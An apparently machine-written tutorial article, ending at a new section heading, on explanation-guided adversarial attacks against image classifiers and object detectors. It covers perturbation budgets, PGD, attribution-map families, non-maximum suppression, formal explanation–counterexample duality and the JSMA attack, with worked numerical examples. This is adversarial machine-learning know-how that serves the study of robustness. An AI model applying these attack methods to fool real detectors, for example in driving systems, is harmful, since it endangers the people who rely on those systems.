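# Adversarial attacks guided by explanations of image classifiers and object detectors

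## What are attribution maps, adversarial perturbations and object detectors?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "fire engine". An object detector returns a labeled box for each object it finds in a picture. An attacker can cause mistakes in both with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the picture that is too small for a person to notice but can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A common way to explain what these models do is an attribution map, a heat map that scores each part of the picture for its contribution to one output of the model. In an explanation-guided attack, or guided attack for short, the attacker computes an attribution map and uses it to decide where to change the picture or which of the model's internal features to disrupt.

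### Adversarial perturbations

The usual formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who treat an attack as a maximisation problem. Take an image x with correct label y, and a model with weights θ. The loss L is the number that training pushes down; it is large when the model's answer is far from the correct one. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

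$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. Without a limit on S, an attacker could make a classifier output "dog" by swapping the cat picture for a dog picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and it has three common forms. An L∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value. A typical choice is 8/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, move by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the range (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026, *TrackFlood*). An L2 budget caps the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread thinly. An L0 budget caps the number of pixels that change but not the size of each change. The form of the budget matters a good deal for guided attacks, because under L∞ the attacker can change every pixel without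 using more of the budget, so ranking the pixels helps little, while under L0 choosing the pixels is a large part of the problem.

An attacker who can read the model's gradients, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, has a simple recipe. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps:

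$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the current image, moves each pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the budget (the operation Π). Gu and colleagues, for example, took 40 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. While an untargeted attack accepts any error, a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong answer, so the attacker replaces y with that answer and decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

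PGD became a standard way to test robustness partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture matters for estimating robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under the worst perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can search every allowed perturbation of a large image, so researchers report accuracy under a strong attack, and the true figure may be lower.

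The damage comes much more from the direction of the change than from its size. Gu and colleagues tested this on six frames of driving video. A detector reported 7.5 objects per frame on the clean frames, 7.3 and 7.7 under two kinds of random noise at 8/255, and 10.5 under an optimised perturbation of the same size. This is the right comparison, but six frames and one draw of each noise are thin evidence, as they acknowledge.

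The methods available to an attacker depend on how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients, while in a black-box attack they see at most its outputs. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly, using the scores it returns to adjust the altered image. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites counts from 50 to more than 600 queries for three published attacks on detectors, and points out that repeated queries may expose the attacker. Alternatively, the attacker can build the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then apply it to the hidden target in the hope that both fail in the same way. The rate at which this works, called transferability, tends to fall when the two models differ in design, because they may rely on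 different features. Optimising against several surrogates at once helps.

A network can be much more accurate against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on perturbed images from CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attack and over 64% accurate against black-box and transfer attacks.

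### Attribution maps

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input value, giving that value's contribution to the model's output. Contributions are measured relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of content, which for images is often a black image. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution, and the families of attribution map differ mainly in how they calculate it.

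The simplest family of attribution maps uses the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel value, dropped the sign, and kept the largest value across the three colour channels. They reasoned that a network is almost linear close to any given image, and that in a linear model the size of a weight is the importance of its input. They also observed that the pixels with large derivatives need the least change to move the score the most. The weakness of a gradient is that it only measures the effect of very small changes to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although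 x is the only reason the output is 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model this is the weight times the input, which is what the pixel adds to the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the products no longer sum to the output in a deep network. A black pixel has the value zero, so its attribution is zero however steep the gradient is, even though it may be an excellent pixel for an attacker to perturb.

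Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs the flat-gradient problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The attributions then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example above, x = 2 with baseline 0 now correctly gets an attribution of 1. However, the attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The two inputs get half the credit each with baseline (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it with baseline (1, 0). Both answers are valid because each compares the point with a different baseline.

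Grad-CAM works on the network's internal features instead of its pixels. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map $A^k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and then add the maps up:

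$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

The ReLU discards locations that count against the class. In the Grad-CAM paper's networks, the result was a 14 × 14 grid, which was then stretched to the size of the image. Grad-CAM therefore marks regions rather than individual pixels. The weights $\alpha_k$ may be more useful than the heatmap to an attacker interested in internal features, because they rank the feature maps directly.

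Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands its value back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the total, which they call relevance, stay the same at every layer. A neuron k passes its relevance $R_k$ to each of its inputs i in proportion to what that input contributed:

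$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the input neuron and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. A neuron with relevance 1 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 0.75 and 0.25. With contributions of 3 and −1, it passes back 1.5 and −0.5, where the negative share marks evidence against the class. When contributions nearly cancel, the denominator nears zero and the shares become very large, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator. Later work extended the method to detectors, where relevance can start from several boxes at once.

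The last family needs no view of the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A patch whose removal costs the class a lot of score is important. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the sliding patch with random masks that darken many areas at once, and defined the importance of a pixel λ as the average score over all masks M that leave it visible:

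$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

They draw each mask as a coarse random grid and enlarge it smoothly, because masking pixels one by one can cause erratic swings in the model's scores. They also introduced the deletion test, now a common way to grade attribution maps, which blanks out pixels in order of importance and measures how fast the class probability falls.

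The families differ in what an attacker needs to use them. In the table, a forward pass runs one image through the network, and a backward pass carries derivatives or relevance from the output back towards the pixels.

| Map | What the attacker must be able to read | Work for one map | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradients | one backward pass | pixels |
| Gradient times input | gradients | one backward pass | pixels |
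| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calls | pixels |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and feature maps | one forward pass, part of a backward pass | coarse grid |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | weights and activations | one backward pass | pixels |
| Occlusion, random masking | outputs only | one forward pass for each patch or mask | patches or smooth regions |

An attacker without access to the target model can still compute any of these maps on a surrogate model. The choice of method matters because the maps often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two attackers who use different methods to find the most important pixels may well perturb different pixels.

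Attacks on explanations instead aim to change the attribution map without changing the prediction. For example, *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) blended faint pixels from a picture of the runner-up class into an image, which changed the explanation but not the label. A few attacks try to fool both the prediction and its explanation.

### Object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per picture, while a detector first produces many candidate predictions, each with a box (four numbers for position and size) and a score for every class. Many designs add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. The original YOLO, an early single-pass detector, divided the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, for a total of 98. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the final confidence of a box is its own confidence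 score times the class probability, so a high value requires both a well-placed box and a recognisable object. Gu and colleagues count 8,400 candidates for recent YOLO models on a 640 × 640 picture, and 300 for RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, work in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that may hold an object, and a second part refines and labels them.

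Most of these candidates are duplicates or background. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap, as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and shifting one of them sideways by half its width lowers the IoU to a third. Non-maximum suppression uses IoU to remove duplicates. For each class, the detector keeps the candidate with the highest score, discards every other candidate that overlaps it beyond a set IoU, and repeats the step with the rest. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, write that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on this step, while YOLO26, YOLOv10 and the transformer-based DETR family learn to give one prediction per object and don't use it.

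The surplus of candidates makes a detector harder to attack. If an attack suppresses only the best candidate for a pedestrian, the detector still finds the pedestrian, because non-maximum suppression keeps the second-best candidate, which it would otherwise have discarded. To hide an object, an attack has to suppress many candidates at once, including ones that never appear in the normal output.

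The surplus also makes detectors harder to explain, since an attribution map explains one number and a detector produces thousands. In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) solved this by tracing a final box back through non-maximum suppression to the neurons that produced it and running Grad-CAM from there. They made one map for the objectness score and another for the class probability. For a correctly detected person, the class map was strong mostly on people, while the objectness map was strong on everything in the street that might be an object. Both maps extended beyond the box, so a detector's decision about one object can depend on parts of the picture well outside its box.

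The usual accuracy score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. For one class, average precision summarises what share of the predicted boxes are correct as the detector goes from reporting only its most confident predictions to reporting nearly all of them. mAP averages this over all classes and, in stricter versions, over several IoU thresholds, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that papers define the terms differently. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, a standard collection of images of everyday scenes.

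### The attacker's goals and the uses of importance

An attack on a classifier can only cause a wrong label, but a detector can fail in more ways. An attacker may hide an object by lowering the objectness or class scores of its candidates, relabel it by optimising towards a chosen wrong class, or invent one by raising scores where there is nothing. Nguyen and colleagues call these vanishing, miscategorization and fabrication. Other attackers aim for any loss of accuracy, and a few, including Gu and colleagues, invent objects only to slow down the software that tracks them. Any of these failures can lower mAP, so mAP is a poor measure for an attack with one specific goal. Studies of such attacks often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked images or objects on which the attacker got the intended result.

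Most attacks on detectors pursue these goals without using explanations. Of the 23 methods that Nguyen and colleagues tabulate, 20 target the class scores and one targets a relevance map. Attackers who do use a notion of importance use it to answer one of three questions.

The most direct use of an attribution map is to choose where to perturb the image. The attacker ranks pixels or regions by attribution and perturbs the highest-ranked ones. In principle, this allows a smaller perturbation, or fewer queries when the target is a black box.

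An attacker can also use an attribution map to choose which features to disrupt. The perturbation may then cover the whole image, and the map is used in the loss that guides it. The attack suppresses either the internal features that the map marks as important or the map itself. Attackers usually hope that this will make the perturbation transfer better to other models, assuming that different models depend on similar evidence.

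A detector produces thousands of candidate predictions, so an attacker with a limited budget must choose which ones to attack. One group of targeted attacks weights each candidate by its task-specific importance, a score that combines the candidate's quality with how hard it is to change its class to the one the attacker chose. Attribution maps also measure importance, but this score ranks the detector's outputs and doesn't use an attribution map.

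## Why does a map of what a model relies on also show where to attack it?

A gradient map and a white-box attack both use the slope of the model's output with respect to each pixel, so an attacker who can read the gradient already has all the information in the map. Whether the map still helps depends mostly on the perturbation budget, as a model with four pixels illustrates.

### A linear example

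Let the model's score be

$$s(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.1x_4$$

and let the image be (0.1, 2, 1, 1), which gives a score of −1.1. Suppose the label changes when the score rises above zero, so the attacker wants to raise it. Because the model is linear, the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) for every image.

Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best attack raises pixels 1, 3 and 4 by 0.1 and lowers pixel 2 by 0.1. The score goes up by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.46. If the attacker uses the map as a mask and changes only the top pixel, the score goes up by 0.30. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker could also change the other three pixels by 0.1 each and gain the remaining 0.16, about a third of the full effect.

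If the attacker can change only one pixel, by up to 1, changing the top pixel raises the score by 3, while changing a random pixel raises it by 1.15 on average. Only the top pixel can change the label, because changing pixel 2, the next best, brings the score to at most −0.1. An L2 budget, which limits the overall size of the change, falls in between. With a limit of 0.1, the best attack spreads the change in proportion to the gradient and raises the score by 0.32, barely more than the 0.30 from changing the top pixel alone.

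Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule. To first order, which means treating the model as linear close to the image, an L∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A mask removes terms from this sum. No term is negative, so to first order a mask can only weaken a white-box L∞ attack. The loss of strength is likely to be larger in a real picture than in the example, because the sensitivity is spread over many more pixels and a mask discards most of the thousands of tiny changes that make a dense attack strong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in a newly initialised network the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times as many pixels make the network twice as vulnerable. They find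 that this growth persists after training unless the regularisation is strong.

A mask is useful when an attacker can change only a few pixels, as under an L0 budget, or only a small area, as with a sticker. A map can also help when the number of queries is limited. An attacker who tests single pixels in random order needs 2.5 tries on average to reach the best one in the example, and about 25,000 in a 224 × 224 image. A good map from a surrogate model could shorten that search a great deal.

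When the target is hidden, a mask can help even under an L∞ budget. Suppose the model in the example is only a surrogate, and the real target's gradient for pixel 2 is +1 instead of −1. The full attack lowers pixel 2, which works against it, so the total gain is 0.26. Changing only the top pixel still gains 0.30. A mask helps if it keeps the pixels where the two models' gradients have the same sign, but the surrogate's map doesn't guarantee that it will.

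### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradient times input measures contribution, which is how much the pixel's current value adds to the score. The two measures can rank the same pixels differently.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Score change from the best nudge of 0.1 | Score change from setting the pixel to 0 |
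|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.30 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | +0.10 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.01 | −0.1 |

Gradient times input ranks pixel 2 first by size. This suits an attacker who can delete a pixel, for example by covering it in black, because deleting pixel 2 lifts the score to 0.9 and changes the label, while deleting pixel 1 makes the score worse for the attacker. An attacker who can only nudge pixels would do better with pixel 1, where the same nudge has three times the effect. Integrated Gradients has the same bias here. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that in a one-layer model, Integrated Gradients divides the change in output in proportion to each weight times the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, this gives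 the same ranking as gradient times input. The deletion test also measures contribution, so a map that does well on it may still be a poor guide to small perturbations.

An attacker also needs a map of the right output. To turn "cat" into "dog", the cat score must fall relative to the dog score, and a pixel that raises both equally is useless however bright it is on the cat map. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, estimate the L2 distance to the nearest wrong label as

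$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq i}\frac{\Psi^i(x) - \Psi^j(x)}{\lVert\nabla\Psi^i(x) - \nabla\Psi^j(x)\rVert}$$

where Ψ is a class score, i is the predicted class and j runs over the others. The gradient that matters is that of the difference between two scores, while the usual attribution map explains only the winning score.

Sensitivity and contribution differ even more under saturation, where the output has stopped responding to an input. In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is zero but Integrated Gradients gives x full credit. The zero gradient is accurate for a change of 0.1, which doesn't affect the output. But it would mislead an attacker with a budget of 1.5 into skipping the only input that can change the output.

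In a nonlinear model, the gradient also changes as the image changes. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that gradients fluctuate more sharply across the input space as networks get deeper, until they resemble white noise. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, but a mask drawn on the clean image stays fixed, and a pixel with a small gradient at the start may have a large one once its neighbours have changed. For L∞ attacks, the best possible perturbation without a mask is at least as strong as the best one with a mask, since the attacker can leave any pixel unchanged. But PGD doesn't always find the best perturbation, so a mask might occasionally lead it to a better one.

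Experiments suggest that the linear approximation carries over fairly well to nonlinear networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms could dominate for perturbations of realistic size, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term usually does. Etmann and colleagues found that their gradient-based estimate correlated closely with the distance that a strong iterative attack found on 1,000 images, both for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, Etmann and colleagues had trained their networks with a penalty on gradients, which probably makes the networks more linear than usual.

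### Sufficient sets and the attacks that break them

A gradient scores pixels one at a time, but a picture often contains several separate pieces of evidence for its label. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, handle this case with logic instead of derivatives. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees a prediction whatever the other pixels are, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. They prove that any explanation and any counterexample differ in the value of at least one pixel they share. Otherwise an image could contain both, and the model would have to give it two labels.

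A classifier of four-pixel black-and-white images might output "cat" if pixels 1 and 2 are both white, or if pixels 3 and 4 are both white. "Cat" then has two explanations, the white pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A counterexample has to blacken one pixel of each pair, so there are four: {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Logicians call a set that contains at least one member of every set in a collection a hitting set. Here the counterexamples are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the explanations, and vice versa.

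Suppose now that all four pixels are white. If an attacker finds the explanation {1, 2} and blackens both pixels, the classifier still outputs "cat" because of pixels 3 and 4. Blackening pixels 1 and 3 instead would change the label. If an image contains ten sufficient sets with no pixel in common, a successful attack must change at least one pixel in each, so at least ten in total, and an attack that changes pixels in only one set will fail. A map made by covering one pixel at a time would not help with the four-pixel image. It would be blank, because covering any single pixel leaves the label unchanged.

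The 2019 theorem is about explanations that hold for every possible input. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the single-image version to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, and traces the idea to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also treats the two results as separate. In contrast to the redundant cat, an example in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) has only one sufficient set, which contains all three features, so changing any one of them can flip the prediction.

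Ignatiev and colleagues tested the theorem on small networks that tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They reduced each image to black and white and let only the pixels in a chosen patch vary. For the 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and they found 20 explanations of one pixel each. Any one of those pixels, if black, guarantees a "5". The only counterexample turns all 20 white, which makes the network output "6". Because the explanations are so redundant, an attacker who changed only 19 of the pixels would fail. The patch had to be small to keep the computation manageable, since the algorithm repeatedly solves NP-hard problems and there may be exponentially many explanations to list.

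The duality also means that attacks can help find explanations. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses batches of sparse adversarial attacks on a text classifier. Each successful attack gives a small set of features, and every explanation must include at least one of them. This narrows the search and reduces the number of slow solver calls. Counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have produced a different answer, are even closer to attacks. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that both come from solving the same optimisation problem, which is to find an input near the original that the model assigns to the desired class.

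An attribution map doesn't guarantee that the pixels it highlights will preserve the label whatever values the other pixels take. A bright region may be sufficient for the label, or necessary, or neither. Most attackers don't need such a strong guarantee, because an L∞ budget allows only small changes to each pixel. Some therefore use a weaker test of sufficiency. For object detectors, *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) sets the other pixels to a fixed masking value.

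### Why adversarially trained models have sparser maps

Limiting an attack to the pixels in a mask weakens it least when a few pixels account for most of the model's sensitivity. In ordinary networks the sensitivity is usually more spread out, and gradient maps look like scattered noise. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images instead of clean ones, makes the maps noticeably sparser.

The first-order rule suggests why. If the training images carry the worst L∞ perturbation of size ε, the training loss is approximately

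$$L(x) + \varepsilon \lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_1$$

where the second term is the sum of the absolute gradients, known as the L1 norm. An L1 penalty favours concentration. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same overall length, but the L1 norm of the spread-out one is 2 and that of the concentrated one is 1. Training against L2 attacks penalises the overall length instead, so it has no such preference.

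Chalasani and colleagues showed that in one-layer models, under some assumptions about the data, L∞ adversarial training pushes a feature's weight towards zero whenever the feature's average association with the label is smaller than ε. They then measured the sparsity of deeper networks' attribution maps with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for sparser maps. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index by 0.081, while an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights raised it by only 0.022 and reduced accuracy more. In logistic regression the two methods did about equally well. Sparse weights therefore don't seem to explain the effect in deep networks, but a penalty on the input gradient could.

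Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They studied a variant of adversarial training in the limit where the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the allowed perturbation shrinks. In this limit, training finds a classifier that minimises the average L1 norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity, among all classifiers that are as accurate as the data permit. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or the usual form of adversarial training with the usual loss.

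Their experiments support this. They trained such networks to separate frogs from ships and measured Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all gradient entries are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. It was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after their variant. Larger training budgets also gave sparser gradients in deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training against L2 attacks slightly reduced sparsity, which is good evidence for the L1 explanation. Most gradient entries ended up close to zero, but few were exactly zero, so a mask still discards part of the gradient.

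Etmann and colleagues had studied a different property of robust models, which is that their maps look like the image. In a linear classifier without a constant term, the distance to the decision boundary is exactly the alignment between image and gradient:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert\nabla\Psi(x)\rVert}$$

For the four-pixel example, this gives 1.1/3.2, or about 0.34. Across networks trained on ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness. Within a single ImageNet network, however, alignment and robustness showed no correlation from image to image, so an attacker can't find the images that are easy to attack by looking for messy maps.

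Sparse maps both help and hinder a guided attack. A mask keeps a larger share of the available damage, but the total damage is smaller because training has shrunk the sum of the gradients. This trade-off may be better for an attacker who uses the robust model only as a surrogate. There is also some evidence that perturbations and maps pick out the same pixels. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that adversarial perturbations fall on class-relevant pixels in the later stages of training, and that using saliency maps to imitate adversarial training made models more robust on four image datasets.

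### Noisy and unfaithful maps

A noisy map can be accurate. If the gradient fluctuates from pixel to pixel, a map that shows this is the best guide for a white-box attacker taking one small step. A clean-looking map can be a worse guide if it doesn't depend on the model.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, barely changed when the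 weights were randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model.

After the model's weights were randomised, maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image is visible in the map regardless of what the model has learned. An attacker who ranks pixels by absolute value may therefore largely be choosing bright pixels and edges. Experiments on guided attacks should compare the map with an edge detector or a map from a randomised network, as well as with random pixels.

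*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, any reasonable map will highlight it, whether or not the weights are random. The paper's experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those from a network with random weights. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but an attacker with a small L0 budget needs to rank the pixels within the object, which is much harder than finding the object.

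For object detectors, how well a saliency map reflects the model's weights may depend more on the detector than on the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) randomised the weights of three detectors and rated by eye how much the maps changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, both single-stage detectors. On the two-stage Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients and its smoothed version scored 5, but the two versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient there, while Faster R-CNN produces a checkerboard pattern that survives the randomisation. The scores rest on 15 images and the researchers' own judgement, so the order of the detectors is tentative, but they give an attacker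 reason to repeat the test on each new detector before trusting its maps.

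## How do attribution maps choose which pixels to change in an attack on a classifier?

The classic attack of this kind is the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is a targeted white-box attack with an L0 budget, the setting where ranking pixels should help most. Attackers who can't read the weights need another source for the map, such as the image itself or explanations that the model's owner publishes.

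### Ranking pixels with the Jacobian

Each round of JSMA starts by computing the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. For MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits, the table has 10 rows, one per digit, and 784 columns, one per pixel. A plain gradient map is the row for the class it explains. The attacker needs the other rows too, because the target class's score has to rise relative to the other classes' scores.

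Papernot and colleagues take the derivatives just before the softmax, the network's last step, which turns scores into probabilities. They found that the softmax produces extreme derivatives that make the map less accurate. Using it would also make half of the selection rule redundant. Probabilities sum to 1, so changing a pixel to raise the target class's probability must lower the other classes' total by the same amount.

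The attacker then gives each pixel i a score for the target class t:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j \neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the classifier's output for the target class or raise the combined output for the other classes. Any other pixel's score is the product of the sizes of its effects on these two outputs. The same rule with the directions reversed finds pixels to darken.

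Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attacker scores pairs, adding up the derivatives of the two pixels and applying the rule to the totals. This way, one pixel can make up for the other failing a condition. The attacker sets both pixels of the best pair to full brightness, removes them from the candidates and computes a new Jacobian for the altered image. The attack stops when the model outputs the target label, when no candidates remain, or when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. In the main experiment, the limit was 14.5% of the image, or 56 rounds of two pixels.

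Suppose a linear model has three classes, with current scores of 4 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", and an attacker wants it to predict "dog". The attacker can choose from four black pixels. The table shows how much each class score changes when the attacker turns a pixel white.

| Pixel | Dog (target) | Cat | Fox | Cat and fox together | JSMA score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
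| 2 | −0.5 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | −4 | −3 | 6 |

Pixel 1 scores zero because it raises the other classes, and pixel 2 scores zero because it lowers "dog". Both can still be used in pairs, which are scored on their combined effect. Pixels 1 and 4 together raise "dog" by 5 and lower the others by 2.5, for a score of 12.5, the highest of the six pairs. After the attacker whitens them, "dog" is at 5 and "cat" at 6, so the label is still "cat". In the next round, the attacker whitens the remaining pair, pixels 2 and 3, which brings "dog" to 5.5 and "cat" down to 2.5, so the attack succeeds after changing four pixels.

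Whitening just pixels 1 and 2 would have been enough, since it puts "dog" at 2.5 and "cat" at 2, but the pair ranks only fourth, with a score of 8.75. The rule counts "fox" as heavily as "cat", and pixel 4 scores well mostly because it suppresses "fox", which was never close to winning. A later variant, Weighted JSMA, corrects this by weighting each class by its current probability. In the example, that is about 94% for "cat" and 5% for "fox", so the weighted rule picks pixels 1 and 2 first.

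Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network. For each of 30,000 MNIST digits, they tried to make the network output each of the nine other labels. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Some labels were much harder to reach than others, with 1 and 7 the hardest. The first map partly predicted which pairs of digits would be difficult, since these tended to be the pairs for which few pixels met the two conditions.

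They also showed altered digits to people recruited online. When up to about 14% of the pixels were changed, participants named the digit correctly 90% of the time, compared with 95% for unaltered digits. Above that level, accuracy fell to 71%. The task was to read the digit rather than spot the tampering, so the result doesn't show that the white specks were invisible.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they come from small greyscale images and a network with no defences. The evaluation also didn't test randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the map rather than from being allowed to turn as many as 112 pixels white. The closest check was a run that started from a blank image, where the pixels JSMA picked formed a recognisable digit for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. This is decent evidence that the map finds pixels relevant to the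 class, but it doesn't measure how much better the map is than random selection.

### A faster version, with random pixels as a control

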